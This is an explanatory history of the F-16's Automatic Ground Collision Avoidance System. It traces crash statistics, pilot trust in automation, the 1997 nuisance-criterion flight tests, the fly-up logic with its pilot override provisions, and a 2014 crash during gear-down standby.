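# How fighter pilots came to trust or override automated flight control systems

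## Crashes into terrain, ignored warnings and the meaning of trust

Automated flight control in fighter aircraft ranges from computers that smooth and limit the pilot's commands to software that takes control from the pilot. A well-documented example of the latter is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which American engineers began work on in 1984. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, by Niedober, Ho and colleagues, describes how the software places the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain, projects its path forward and, if that path meets the ground, flies a last-second recovery and hands back control. Engineers later extended the idea to collisions between aircraft, and by the 2020s AI agents (software that chooses an aircraft's manoeuvres from moment to moment) were flying whole practice dogfights. Pilots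 can switch Auto GCAS off, so it protects only those willing to leave it on.

Fighter pilots relied on computers to fly their aircraft well before automatic collision avoidance reached the squadrons. In a fly-by-wire fighter such as the F-16, the stick sends electrical signals to a computer, which moves the control surfaces and keeps the aircraft within set limits however hard the pilot pulls. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes fighters of this type as "already essentially controlled by computer", which is why engineers could add collision avoidance largely as software. Collision avoidance was new because it made manoeuvres that the pilot had not commanded.

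### How a working fighter hits the ground

Engineers built Auto GCAS to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground because he or she does not see the danger or sees it too late. The US Air Force lost 98 aircraft, 190 lives and $1.7 billion in such crashes between 1987 and 1996, according to Moroze and Snow's *Causes and Remedies of Controlled Flight into Terrain*, a 1999 review from the Air Force Research Laboratory. Fighters and similar types made up 71 per cent of the cases.

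These accidents cause a disproportionate share of deaths. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Life or Death 250 Milliseconds* reports that the US Navy and Marine Corps lost 40 F/A-18 fighters between 2006 and 2016, and that collisions with the ground or with other aircraft accounted for 35 per cent of the losses but 73 per cent of the deaths. For the F-16, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page cites Air Force statistics in which flight into terrain causes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of pilot deaths. The gap probably exists because a pilot whose engine has failed usually knows it and can eject, whereas a pilot who is unaware of the ground has no reason to.

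Fighter pilots also fly near the ground on purpose, partly because hills hide a low aircraft from radar. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* lists low-level missions, attacks on ground targets and air combat manoeuvres among the things a collision avoidance system must leave pilots free to do. Airliners mostly hit terrain in cloud or poor visibility (87 per cent of the landing-phase accidents in one analysis that Moroze and Snow cite), but in the Air Force 78 per cent of these crashes happened by day and 72 per cent in weather good enough to fly by eye. The Air Force did most of its flying in those conditions, so the figures don't show that daylight is dangerous. Still, many of these pilots could have seen the ground if they had been looking at it and had understood what they saw.

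Pilots who flew into terrain were often paying attention to something else. Moroze and Snow reviewed reports of 254 accidents and found that over half listed at least one factor that reduces a pilot's awareness of the situation: spatial disorientation, attention fixed on one thing, too many tasks at once, or a visual illusion. Disorientation occurs because the inner ear doesn't sense motion reliably in flight. In a long, steady turn its signal fades, and the pilot may feel level while banked and descending. A pilot fixated on a target or an opponent can simply stop checking altitude. Crews with 100 to 300 hours on their aircraft type had more of these accidents than chance would predict, but crews with over 4,000 hours had them too.

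The remaining cause of crashes into terrain is G-induced loss of consciousness. Hard manoeuvring pushes blood towards the legs and abdomen, so less returns to the heart and the brain runs short of oxygen. In *From G tolerance to physiological state monitoring*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that vision typically dims and then fails before the pilot loses consciousness, though a rapid onset may give little warning. In the surveys they collect, 14.8 per cent of 809 British fighter aircrew reported losing consciousness this way at least once, as did 9 per cent of 65 Australian pilots and 8.2 per cent of 594 Chinese aircrew. Those figures may be low, because high G also seems to interfere with forming new memories.

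How long a pilot is unconscious matters more here than how often it happens. *The +Gz recovery of consciousness curve* (Whinnery, Forster and Rogers, 2014) analysed 760 episodes in human centrifuges, where the operators stopped the run as soon as the subject passed out. Unconsciousness lasted 10.4 seconds on average, with a range of 1 to 38 seconds. It lasted about 14 seconds when the g was reduced slowly and about 8 when it was reduced quickly, but reducing it even faster did not shorten it further. A jet in a steep dive can lose 500 feet a second, so it would lose about 5,200 feet during an average episode. That figure understates the problem, because the study timed unconsciousness only until signs such as returning muscle tone and purposeful eye movement, and Wang and colleagues note that confusion and slow responses can persist after a person wakes.

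### Why warnings were not enough

The obvious remedy was to warn the pilot, and in civil aviation this partly worked. In the mid-1970s the US Federal Aviation Administration required airliners to carry ground proximity warning systems, which sound an alarm when the aircraft is closing on terrain. Moroze and Snow report that accidents of this kind fell from about nine a year to about four, and then stayed there. One reason may be that pilots reacted slowly. Two airlines told their crews to climb immediately after a hard alert, but their flight recorder data showed that pilots took 5.4 seconds on average to react, and some took 13. Other crews did not react at all. The pilots of a Sukhoi Superjet that hit Mount Salak in Indonesia in 2012 had disregarded several terrain warnings, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

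The same approach did worse in fighters. Niedober and colleagues report that pilots switched warning systems off because of nuisance activations, alarms they judged unnecessary or too early. An alarm is also useless to an unconscious pilot, and a disoriented pilot may misread it or fly the wrong escape manoeuvre, such as pulling hard while the aircraft is upside down. A Pentagon study of 2005–06 found that the rate of controlled flight into terrain had not changed even though the services had added many ground warning systems.

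Much of the nuisance alarm problem arises because real threats are rare, so even an accurate detector can give mostly false warnings. Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that pilots make 10,000 low passes and the aircraft is about to hit the ground on exactly one of them. A detector catches 99 per cent of real threats and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of safe passes. It produces about 100 false warnings on the 9,999 safe passes and almost certainly a true one on the dangerous pass. The probability that any given warning is genuine is therefore 0.99 / (0.99 + 99.99), or just under 1 per cent.

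Adjusting the threshold helps less than one might hope. If the designer cuts false alarms tenfold, to 0.1 per cent of safe passes, and accepts that the detector will catch only 90 per cent of threats, there are still about 11 false warnings for each real one, and one threat in ten arrives with no warning. Most warnings are false because the danger is rare (its base rate is low), and no threshold changes that. Parasuraman and Riley, whose 1997 paper on the use of automation set much of the field's vocabulary, blame designers for often ignoring the base rate when they trade false alarms against misses.

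Niedober and colleagues also argue that pilots' reaction time makes automatic recovery necessary. Earlier research had shown that even an alert pilot who is fully aware of the situation needs at least 2 seconds to begin a proper recovery reliably, but pilots consider a recovery premature if it starts more than about 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. A warning that leaves enough time to react must therefore always seem too early to the pilot, whereas an automatic recovery needs no reaction time. This reasoning depends on pilots judging an early alarm as harshly as an early pull-up. They might well tolerate an early alarm better than an early takeover, although their readiness to switch alarms off suggests that their tolerance is limited.

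N. Krause, an Air Force Safety Center analyst, read the reports of 229 accidents and incidents and estimated that a warning would probably have prevented 56 per cent of them and an automatic recovery 72 per cent, according to Moroze and Snow. These figures are one person's judgements, and Krause presumably assumed that the pilot had left the system on. On this estimate, the case for automation rested on the accidents that warnings would not have prevented, and on pilots accepting it.

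### Trust and reliance

Whether pilots accept such a system is usually discussed as a question of trust, which researchers have defined in several ways. The most widely used definition comes from work on organisations by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), who define trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control it. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) applies this definition to machines. The pilot of a fighter with Auto GCAS is vulnerable in two ways, because the system might fail to act when the ground is close, or might act when it is not and spoil an attack. A pilot can trust the system more in one of these respects than in the other. When Niedober and colleagues asked engineers to mark on a graph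 how far pilots trusted the system, one engineer insisted on making two marks, one for trust that it would save the aircraft and one for trust that it would not interfere.

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that most later work on the subject cites, prefers to call trust an attitude because trusting a system doesn't always lead to using it. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, and the attitude shapes an intention, which may or may not lead to action. Lee and See write that "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". Workload, time pressure and pilots' confidence in their own skill can all affect whether they use a system, so a pilot may trust a system and not use it, or use it without much trust.

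An experiment with F-16 pilots shows the second possibility. For *Effect of false alarm rate on pilot use and trust of automation*, a 1998 thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Cafarelli had Air Force pilots fly simulated combat missions with a missile warning sensor set to one of three false alarm rates. As false alarms increased, the pilots trusted the sensor less, chose a lower level of automation, reacted more slowly to alerts and took more missile hits. But even pilots who said they had little trust in the sensor preferred some automation to switching it off. Cafarelli attributes this to the difficulty and danger of the task, which made even a poor missile warning worth having. Ground warnings may have fared worse because pilots felt able to avoid the ground without help.

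The opposite error is to assume that someone who did not use a system distrusted it. *How Automation Distrust Leads to Pilot Deaths* (Brill, Rupert and Swanberg, 2017) gives as an example the 2015 crash of a US Army Black Hawk helicopter in the Gulf of Mexico, which killed eleven people. The crew became disoriented in fog at night, set up the automatic hover, and engaged it far too late. Distrust could explain the delay, but so could the disorientation, since a confused and overloaded crew may be slow to use even a system they trust completely.

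Parasuraman and Riley named two ways that reliance on automation goes wrong, misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation too much, or in conditions it was not designed for. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Disuse is neglecting or rejecting automation that would have helped, as when a pilot turns off a ground warning. Pilots would be misusing Auto GCAS if they flew more recklessly because they expected it always to pull up in time. Lyons and colleagues took that risk seriously because the system's designers had aimed to prevent at most 98 per cent of the kinds of crash seen in the past.

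Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can actually do. Lee and See plot trust against capability. Points on the diagonal show trust that matches capability, points above it show over-trust, and points below it show under-trust. More trust is therefore not always better, and a survey in which pilots report high trust is hard to interpret without knowing how good the system is. Lee and See also use the term "resolution" for how finely trust tracks capability. A pilot who feels much the same about a system that works nine times in ten and one that works 999 times in 1,000 has poor resolution, even if the average level of trust is about right.

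Pilots rely on Auto GCAS by leaving it switched on, letting it finish a recovery, and otherwise flying as if it were not there. This kind of reliance is unusual because pilots do not call on the system when they need it.

### Ten levels of automation

Researchers often compare how much different systems leave to the pilot by using a ten-level scale from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. The scale runs from level 1, where the human does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out, to level 10, where the computer decides whether to do the job at all and whether to tell anyone. The levels that matter most for fighters are in between. *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014) describes level 5 as the computer acting only if the human approves, and level 6 as the computer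 allowing a limited time for a veto and then acting.

At level 7 the computer does the whole job without prior approval and always tells the human afterward what it did. Most of the test pilots and engineers surveyed chose this level for Auto GCAS. The fit is not exact, because a pilot who sees a takeover coming can pull up first, which makes the system a little like level 6.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that such scales predict how well people and machines will perform together. A more specific difficulty for fighters is that the scale ranks systems by who decides and who is told, but not by how long the computer keeps control. A recovery lasting a few seconds and an AI agent flying an entire engagement could both be rated level 7.

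Sheridan thinks time may be the better guide to when automation should take control. He suggests that it should do so when a person must act within a well-defined time window, if only to give the person time to recover. He asks whether anyone can define such situations well enough, and how long the automation should wait before it steps in.

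## 1984 to 1998: how late an automatic takeover must come

Auto GCAS began as safety equipment for a different experiment. In 1984 the US Air Force was using a modified F-16, the AFTI/F-16 (Advanced Fighter Technology Integration), to test software that aimed the gun and dropped bombs by itself. The aircraft could release an unguided bomb from a hard turn 200 feet above the ground. That left the test pilots almost no room if something went wrong, so the engineers added an automatic recovery to protect them.

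The first version relied on a radar altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground below, and covered only part of the F-16's range of speeds and manoeuvres. A radar altimeter can't detect a hill ahead of the aircraft, so the team flew its bombing runs over level ground such as dry lakebeds. *Aircraft ground collision avoidance and autorecovery systems device* (Bice, Howard and Skoog, 1990), a patent from this period, describes how the computer calculated the height the aircraft would lose in a recovery from its current state, and from that the altitude at which the fly-up (the automatic recovery manoeuvre) should begin.

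Between 1990 and 1992 the engineers added digital terrain maps, stored grids of ground heights, so the computer could compare the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain ahead. In 118 flights from June 1991 to January 1993, the recovery kept the AFTI/F-16 above floors set as low as 50 feet. The engineers also noticed that an automatic fly-up could start later than a manual one and so caused fewer nuisance activations. According to Niedober and colleagues, the Air Force still treated the system as test support rather than as a research project in its own right.

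In 1995, an undetected failure made the AFTI/F-16's automatic bombing system start a 5 g barrel roll towards the ground from 500 feet. Auto GCAS took over at 420 feet, with the aircraft flying at about 460 knots, diving at 13 degrees and banked past the vertical, and the aircraft bottomed out at 290 feet. The pilot was conscious and reacted only half a second after the software did, but analysts later calculated that this delay would have taken the aircraft another 475 feet down, to 185 feet below ground level. Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, counts the event as a prevented loss of the aircraft.

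Even so, by 1996 the Air Force had no money for further development, so the team looked for partners abroad, and Sweden joined and shared the cost. *Results of a Joint US/Swedish Auto Ground Collision Avoidance System Program* (Swihart, Barfield and colleagues, 1998) lists the Swedish defence procurement agency and the manufacturer Saab alongside the Air Force Research Laboratory, the Flight Test Center at Edwards Air Force Base, NASA and Lockheed Martin. The two countries were considering the technology for the F-16 and Saab's JAS 39 Gripen. Before they could build a system that squadrons would leave switched on, they had to find out when an automatic takeover would come too early.

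### The nuisance flight tests

In *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) identify excessive nuisance warnings as the main limitation of the ground collision systems of the time. Engineers could not remove these warnings without knowing at what point pilots considered a warning a nuisance, so the joint team set out to measure that point in flight.

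The tests ran from January to October 1997. Niedober and colleagues also put the flights in 1997, but they cite a report on the nuisance criteria, by K. Prosser, dated 1996. Either the 1996 date is a mistake or the report describes preparatory work. The 1997 date fits better with the rest of the history, since the Swedish partnership that made the flights possible began only after the American money ran out in 1996.

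Test pilots flew an F-16 toward the ground from a range of starting conditions and began a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. They squeezed a trigger, and the autopilot rolled the wings level and pulled 5 g, so the manoeuvre was the same every time and only its timing depended on the pilot. If a run felt comfortable, the pilot went lower on the next run from the same starting conditions. After every recovery the pilot gave an anxiety rating, which the engineers used to tell whether the pilot had accidentally started earlier or later than intended.

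The engineers compared these ratings with the time left before the last moment when a recovery would still clear the ground. Recoveries seemed early if they began more than about 1.5 seconds before that moment, and necessary if they began later. This 1.5-second interval became known as the nuisance budget.

The number is tentative because it came from only a few test pilots, on planned runs where they knew a pull-up was coming. Squadron pilots might want more room than that near the ground, or might resent an interruption at 1.5 seconds if they were about to release a weapon. The tests also measured when pilots wanted to pull up, not when they would object to a computer doing it for them, and a pilot who would choose to recover at 1.5 seconds may not mind an automatic recovery at 1.7.

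Skoog counts over 40 evaluation pilots and more than 2,500 automatic recoveries in 22 years of work on the AFTI/F-16. For a new round of flights from 2009, Skoog planned to start dives over smooth terrain with at least 4 seconds to spare and work down through 3 and 2 seconds to 1.5, stopping sooner if the crew reached its comfort threshold. Because 1.5 seconds was the minimum, these dives could not show whether some pilots would have gone closer.

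### Aggressive and timely

The tests showed that an automatic recovery must be both aggressive and timely for pilots to accept it. An aggressive recovery uses a large part of the manoeuvring ability the aircraft has at that moment. A timely one starts late enough not to annoy the pilot and early enough to miss the ground.

Niedober and colleagues explain these requirements by describing how pilots judge danger. A pilot has a mental model of what the aircraft can do, looks at the terrain ahead, picks the best escape path and adds a margin for uncertainty, which grows in turbulence, in poor visibility or when the aircraft's attitude is changing fast. A gentle recovery has to begin early, and a pilot who knows that a harder pull would work later will see it as premature, so a timely system has to recover aggressively.

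Niedober and colleagues also conclude that the time limit is the same for all aircraft, since the aggressive requirement already accounts for differences in performance. A transport that climbs poorly would need to start its recovery much further from a mountain than an F-16 would, but its pilots would still object only if the recovery started more than about 1.5 seconds before the transport's own last possible moment. This is plausible, but the figure comes from flights in F-16s, so it is a prediction for tankers and transports. Pilots with passengers or a heavy load might well want to pull up earlier and more gently.

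Engineers still use the same two words. Altunkaya and Özkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, call "timely and aggressive" the consensus definition of a nuisance-free recovery and put it in mathematical form. Let h(t) be the aircraft's altitude during the recovery, T(t) the height of the terrain and B a fixed safety buffer. A recovery is timely if

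min |h(t) − T(t)| = B

so that at its closest the aircraft comes down exactly to the buffer and no further. It is aggressive if at least one control command, such as pitch rate, stays at its permitted maximum from the start of the manoeuvre until the closest point.

Their simulated F-16 avoided the ground in 849 of 850 random dives without a nuisance activation by this definition. The definition is convenient because a computer can check it, but it ignores what the pilot would accept. It allows no early start beyond the buffer, so it is stricter than the 1997 result, which found that pilots would accept a recovery up to 1.5 seconds early.

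### Why time works better than height

Earlier efforts had measured nuisance by distance above the ground. The 1990 patent already accounted for the height a recovery would use, so its fly-up altitude changed with the aircraft's flight state. The new step in 1997 was to express the pilot's margin on top of that height in seconds. Skoog prefers time because it removes the effects of speed and dive angle and takes the aircraft's performance into account.

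A simple calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that a fighter is diving at 30 degrees over flat ground at 250 metres a second (about 490 knots), with its wings level, and pulls 5 g, so that the wings produce five times the aircraft's weight in lift. Gravity cancels roughly one g of that, which leaves 4 g, or 39.2 m/s², to bend the flight path upwards. If the path is an arc of a circle, its radius is

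r = v² / a = 250² / 39.2 ≈ 1,593 m

and the height lost before the aircraft is level is

r × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 213 m.

The pull-up must therefore start at least 213 m above the ground. Before the pull-up, the aircraft is descending at 250 × sin 30° = 125 m/s, so it loses about 188 m in 1.5 seconds. A recovery that starts higher than about 401 m above the ground (213 + 188) will seem too early.

The same calculation for a shallower and a steeper dive at the same speed gives very different heights:

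| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-up | Height covered in 1.5 seconds | Height above which a recovery seems early |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 degrees | 24 m | 65 m | 89 m |
| 30 degrees | 213 m | 188 m | 401 m |
| 60 degrees | 796 m | 325 m | 1,121 m |

No single altitude would suit all three dives. A recovery at 401 m would irritate a pilot in the shallow dive, who could safely continue for several more seconds, and would come far too late in the steep one. Even adding a fixed margin of 188 m to the height needed for the pull-up would be wrong, since 188 m amounts to more than 4 seconds in the shallow dive and less than 1 second in the steep one.

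The sketch leaves out several things a real system must handle. An aircraft that is banked or upside down has to roll before it can pull away from the ground. At 120 degrees a second, the rate at which the bombing system rolled the AFTI/F-16 in 1995, turning upright from fully inverted takes 1.5 seconds, during which the aircraft in the example would drop at least another 188 m. The g also takes time to build. If it rises steadily over one second, the effect is roughly that of starting the pull half a second late, which adds about 62 m to the height lost. Treating the upward pull as a constant 4 g, however, slightly overstates the height lost, by about 3 m in the 30-degree dive and by more in the steeper one.

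Rolling and the build-up of g raise the last safe height, but they don't change the 1.5 seconds, because pilots count it back from that height. Uneven terrain and errors in the map or sensors are more troublesome, because they mean the computer can't locate the last safe point with certainty.

### Can a warning avoid being a nuisance?

Niedober and colleagues contrast the 1.5-second result with the 2 seconds an alert pilot needs to react, and argue that no warning system can be free of nuisance warnings.

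In the 30-degree dive, the aircraft descends 250 m in 2 seconds, so the warning has to sound about 463 m above the ground. The pilot would consider any warning above 401 m too early, so this one would sound 62 m too high, or half a second too soon.

The 2-second figure matters because such a general conclusion rests on a margin of only half a second. Pilots can sometimes react faster. The AFTI/F-16's pilot in 1995 reacted within half a second of the automatic recovery, though a test pilot on a low bombing run is about as ready to react as anyone could be. Designers also have to allow for slow reactions, and airline crews took 5.4 seconds on average to respond to a hard alert, which suggests that 2 seconds is a short allowance. A real warning system would need to sound earlier still, to cover errors in its map and sensors. The argument's use of the 2-second figure therefore looks sound.

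The assumption that pilots object to an early alarm as much as to an early pull-up is weaker, because the flight tests did not include alarms. Saab's later version for the Gripen alerts the pilot about 1.5 to 2.5 seconds before it takes over, which suggests that its engineers saw a difference between the two. Pilots did turn off earlier warning systems, but many of those systems sounded when there was no danger, or far earlier than 2 seconds before the last moment. Their reaction is therefore weak evidence of how pilots would respond to an accurate alarm that is half a second early.

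Warnings can work even if every useful one is something of a nuisance. A pilot may put up with a warning that comes slightly too early if it is nearly always right. The US Navy kept to warnings on its F/A-18s and reduced false alarms by having the computer check two escape routes, rolling level before pulling up and pulling while still banked. The system gives no warning as long as either route is open. By October 2014 the Navy credited the system with six saves in the F/A-18, and the Naval Safety Center had found a statistically significant fall in crashes into terrain after its introduction. This is the best evidence against treating automation as the only remedy.

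### A limit, a trigger or an allowance for error

Published accounts disagree about how Auto GCAS uses the 1.5 seconds. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, a companion study of the test pilots, Koltai, Ho and colleagues write that the system performs its recovery when 1.5 seconds remain to avoid the ground. Niedober and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the companion study, write that the 1.5 seconds formed the "allowable error budget" for the software. The fly-up begins exactly at the nuisance boundary in the first account, whereas in the second it begins somewhere inside that boundary.

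The second account makes more engineering sense. The computer cannot determine the last safe moment exactly, because its map, its estimate of the aircraft's position and its prediction of the recovery all contain errors. It must start the recovery early enough to be safe even if those errors add up in the dangerous direction. If it starts more than 1.5 seconds early, pilots will find the system intrusive. The engineers therefore had 1.5 seconds to divide among all the sources of error, and Skoog's test objectives include measuring how much of that time the navigation, the terrain data and the autopilot each used.

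Shallow flight near the ground is the hardest case for such a budget. Suppose the map could be wrong by 30 m. The aircraft descends that far in about a quarter of a second in the 30-degree dive, but takes 0.7 seconds in the 10-degree dive, nearly half the budget. Pilots who hardly notice the system in steep attacks could therefore still find it annoying on a low-level route.

Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, as saying that the team designed the system to activate with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds of available reaction time. In the 30-degree example, the fly-up would begin between 244 m and 313 m above the ground, well below the 401 m at which pilots start to find it early. So Koltai and colleagues have probably described the outer limit as if it were the trigger. The pilots they interviewed said that Auto GCAS does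 not activate sooner than they would act themselves, as one would expect if it usually activates after the 1.5-second point.

The magazine describes the 1.5 seconds as time "from impact", which can't be literally correct. In the example, an aircraft 1.5 seconds from hitting the ground is 188 m up, and the pull-up alone needs 213 m. The boundary that pilots identified is 1.5 seconds before the last chance to recover, or about 3.2 seconds before impact in this dive.

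With the criterion settled, the joint team built a system that covered the F-16's full range of speeds and attitudes, and flew it on the AFTI/F-16 from July to November 1998. This was the first programme devoted to developing Auto GCAS.

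## 1998 to 2014: the automatic recovery and the pilot's ways to overrule it

The system that the joint team flew in 1998 was the basis of the one squadrons received in 2014. Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012) write in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* that the later programme updated the 1998 design to run on newer F-16s. They also say that the 1998 flights used a fleet F-16, which Fergione, Weigelt and colleagues (1998) describe in *Testing of an Automatic, Low Altitude, All Terrain Ground Collision Avoidance System* as a production-representative F-16D. Niedober and colleagues instead name the AFTI/F-16, perhaps because its team ran the tests. If the other two accounts are right, the recovery had worked on a more or less ordinary fighter by the end of 1998.

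### From terrain map to fly-up

The computer first uses satellite and inertial navigation to locate the aircraft on the digital terrain map, which lets it check the ground several miles away in any direction.

Each time the program runs, it next predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a fly-up began at that moment, with a roll to wings level and then a 5 g pull. The computer compares the ground with this recovery path, not the aircraft's current path. A pilot can therefore dive straight at a hillside, and the system will not intervene as long as a fly-up would still clear it.

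The computer then reduces the map to a terrain profile, a side view of the ground ahead. Griffin and colleagues describe how it scans a fan-shaped area that starts at the aircraft's nose and widens with distance. The fan leans into a turn, and in a steep dive it becomes an octagon because the aircraft could pull out in any direction. The program divides the area into strips across the flight path and keeps only the highest point in each. This simplification is cautious because it treats a peak at the edge of the fan as if it stood directly ahead. In mountains, it could cause a fly-up where a pilot would have flown past the peak.

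The comparison itself is simple. Let z(x) be the aircraft's predicted height at a distance x ahead during the recovery, T(x) the highest ground at that distance and m a margin for errors in the map, the sensors and the prediction. The computer orders a fly-up as soon as

z(x) − T(x) ≤ m

for any x in the profile.

Suppose, for example, that a fighter is flying level at 250 metres a second, 150 m above a valley floor, towards a ridge 400 m high. It must climb 250 m to clear the crest. If the 5 g pull again follows an arc with a radius of 1,593 m, the forward distance needed for the climb is

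√(1,593² − (1,593 − 250)²) ≈ 857 m.

With no margin, the fly-up has to start 857 m, or 3.4 seconds, before the ridge. A 30 m margin increases the distance to 902 m, so the fly-up starts about 0.18 seconds sooner, which uses an eighth of the 1.5-second nuisance budget.

When the comparison shows that a fly-up is needed, a program called the coupler sends pitch, roll and yaw commands to the flight controls. A fault in the coupler could crash the aircraft, so it runs inside the flight control computer, which has several redundant channels. The map and the collision calculation can run on ordinary avionics without that redundancy. To make this safe, the engineers added monitors that check every component and block the fly-up if something seems wrong. A failure should therefore leave the pilot without protection rather than cause an unnecessary fly-up.

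The system returns control as soon as the threat has passed. In Griffin and colleagues' diagram, each recovery request includes a "termination angle", presumably the climb angle at which the pull can stop. The pilot may not be ready to fly by then. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) cites research that found total incapacitation after G-induced loss of consciousness lasts 28 seconds, far longer than a fly-up. If the aircraft descended again in that time, the same calculation should trigger a second fly-up.

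Whether an automatic recovery works depends partly on engine power, because the system cannot move the throttle. In The Aviationist's *F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2015), an Air Force flight surgeon explains that an aircraft with its throttle at idle quickly loses the ability to manoeuvre, while in other cases the best recovery would need less power. If the throttle setting makes a recovery impossible, the system can only notify the pilot.

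### Why preventing the crash comes third

Griffin and colleagues list three requirements in order of precedence: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Niedober and colleagues call the second "do not impede" and the third "avoid collision". The system therefore becomes inactive whenever an attempt to avoid the ground might damage the aircraft or keep the pilot from carrying out the mission.

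Shapiro gives the Air Force's wording of each. Under the first, the system must not make the aircraft depart from controlled flight, exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot, or endanger either. The second covers the low flying and combat manoeuvres already described, and close formation, where a sudden 5 g pull could hit another aircraft. The duty to manoeuvre away from the ground comes third.

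Because of this order, the system fails to save some pilots whom a less restrained one might save. For instance, if a monitor detects a fault in the navigation data, the system stays inactive even though its estimate of the aircraft's position may still be accurate enough to avoid a mountain. This matters little if the pilot is conscious, but an unconscious pilot may have no other chance of recovery.

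Accepting that loss is reasonable because real threats are rare. A system that acted in doubtful cases would mostly act when nothing was wrong, and pilots would stop using it. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, cite a pilot who expected that a single mistake by Auto GCAS would probably lead pilots to turn it off.

For example, a hypothetical system that could prevent 98 per cent of crashes would prevent only about 88 per cent (0.98 × 0.9) if pilots switched it off for a tenth of their flying. This assumes that tenth is otherwise as risky as the rest. A more restrained system that could prevent only 92 per cent would do better if pilots always left it on.

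The second rule ranks the mission above the pilot's life, but in practice the two should seldom conflict, because no mission requires a pilot to fly past the last point at which the aircraft can avoid the ground. They conflict when the computer cannot calculate that point precisely, because a larger margin for error protects the pilot better but interrupts more attacks.

Hobbs and Li classify Auto GCAS as a form of run time assurance, in which a simple program that engineers fully understand monitors a controller whose behaviour they cannot verify in advance, and intervenes only at a safety limit. The controller is often a neural network, but in Auto GCAS it is the pilot. The program acts only on the aircraft's position and motion, so it doesn't need to detect whether the pilot is asleep, confused or flying boldly.

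The developers made strong claims for what the system could prevent. The engineers whom Niedober and colleagues interviewed based their trust on tests showing that it would avoid a collision in 98 per cent of cases. Griffin and colleagues write that flight tests showed it could prevent all historic F-16 crashes into terrain that happened with the landing gear up. The two claims may be compatible if the other 2 per cent were landing accidents or involved other aircraft types, but neither paper lists the crashes. Both figures apply only to a system that is switched on and working, and they measure how many past accidents it could have prevented, not the chance that the next fly-up will succeed.

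### What the pilot sees and what the pilot can do

Before a fly-up, two chevrons move towards each other on the head-up display, the glass panel through which the pilot looks forward. The fly-up begins when they meet. Shapiro writes that the system prompts the pilot to avoid the ground and takes control if the pilot does nothing. Griffin and colleagues' diagram shows the notice to the pilot and the command to recover as separate outputs, so the fly-up does not depend on the pilot seeing the chevrons. Neither account gives the time between the first cue and the fly-up.

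The chevrons give an alert pilot a chance to pull up before the automatic recovery begins, and they show a surprised pilot what the aircraft is about to do. Hobbs and Li warn that too much information on a display like this can distract pilots or lead them to trust the system too much. Pilots later disagreed about whether the chevrons helped.

After the fly-up has begun, the pilot can still use the stick, at least to strengthen the recovery. Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology* describes a student pilot who fainted in a hard turn, regained consciousness during the fly-up and added g to the manoeuvre. However, Griffin and colleagues write that the coupler must at times cancel the pilot's inputs. They don't explain when, but the obvious cases are an unconscious pilot slumped against the stick and a disoriented one pulling the wrong way.

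It is less clear how a pilot can stop the automatic recovery. Lockheed Martin mentions a "pilot override function" but does not say whether it is a switch, a certain force on the stick or both. Griffin and colleagues give no force either. If light pressure on the stick were enough, an unconscious pilot could cancel the recovery by accident, but requiring a hard push would slow a pilot trying to stop a mistaken fly-up. A separate switch would avoid accidental cancellation, but the pilot would have to find it within a second or two.

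The pilot can also turn the system off before it acts, as the remark cited by Hobbs and Li implies. This needs no quick reaction, but it leaves a pilot who later faints or becomes disoriented unprotected. Hobbs and Li also list "variable risk tolerance" among the system's design principles, because what counts as a nuisance differs between missions. They do not describe the settings a pilot or squadron can choose.

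### Standby when the wheels are down

Lowering the landing gear puts Auto GCAS on standby. Every landing is a deliberate descent into the ground, so a computer that compares the recovery path with the terrain would otherwise eventually trigger a fly-up on a good approach. Engineers studied a version that would work with the gear down. Griffin and colleagues report that it would have had to detect whether the aircraft was lined up with the runway and, if not, fly it around for another attempt. The study found that this would be hard to build in and likely to cause nuisance recoveries, so the team proposed optional automatic landing aids instead.

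Within months of the system's arrival in the squadrons, a fatal crash showed the danger of flying with it in standby. On 1 December 2014 an F-16 pilot on a combat deployment in the Middle East was returning to base before dawn because his wingman's landing gear door had malfunctioned. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on the crash describes a 32-second descent from 3,000 feet above sea level to the ground, at 1,680 feet. The pilot turned towards the runway and radioed his wingman, but he did not try to stop the descent until the last second, and he died on impact.

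Flight data showed that the ground avoidance systems were working as designed. The aircraft had automatically disabled Auto GCAS, two other ground avoidance functions and the spoken "altitude" warning because the gear handle was down. The only remaining cue was a flashing height setting in the corner of the head-up display. Trying to level off after a long, steady descent can feel like climbing, and the investigators concluded that the pilot was disoriented without knowing it.

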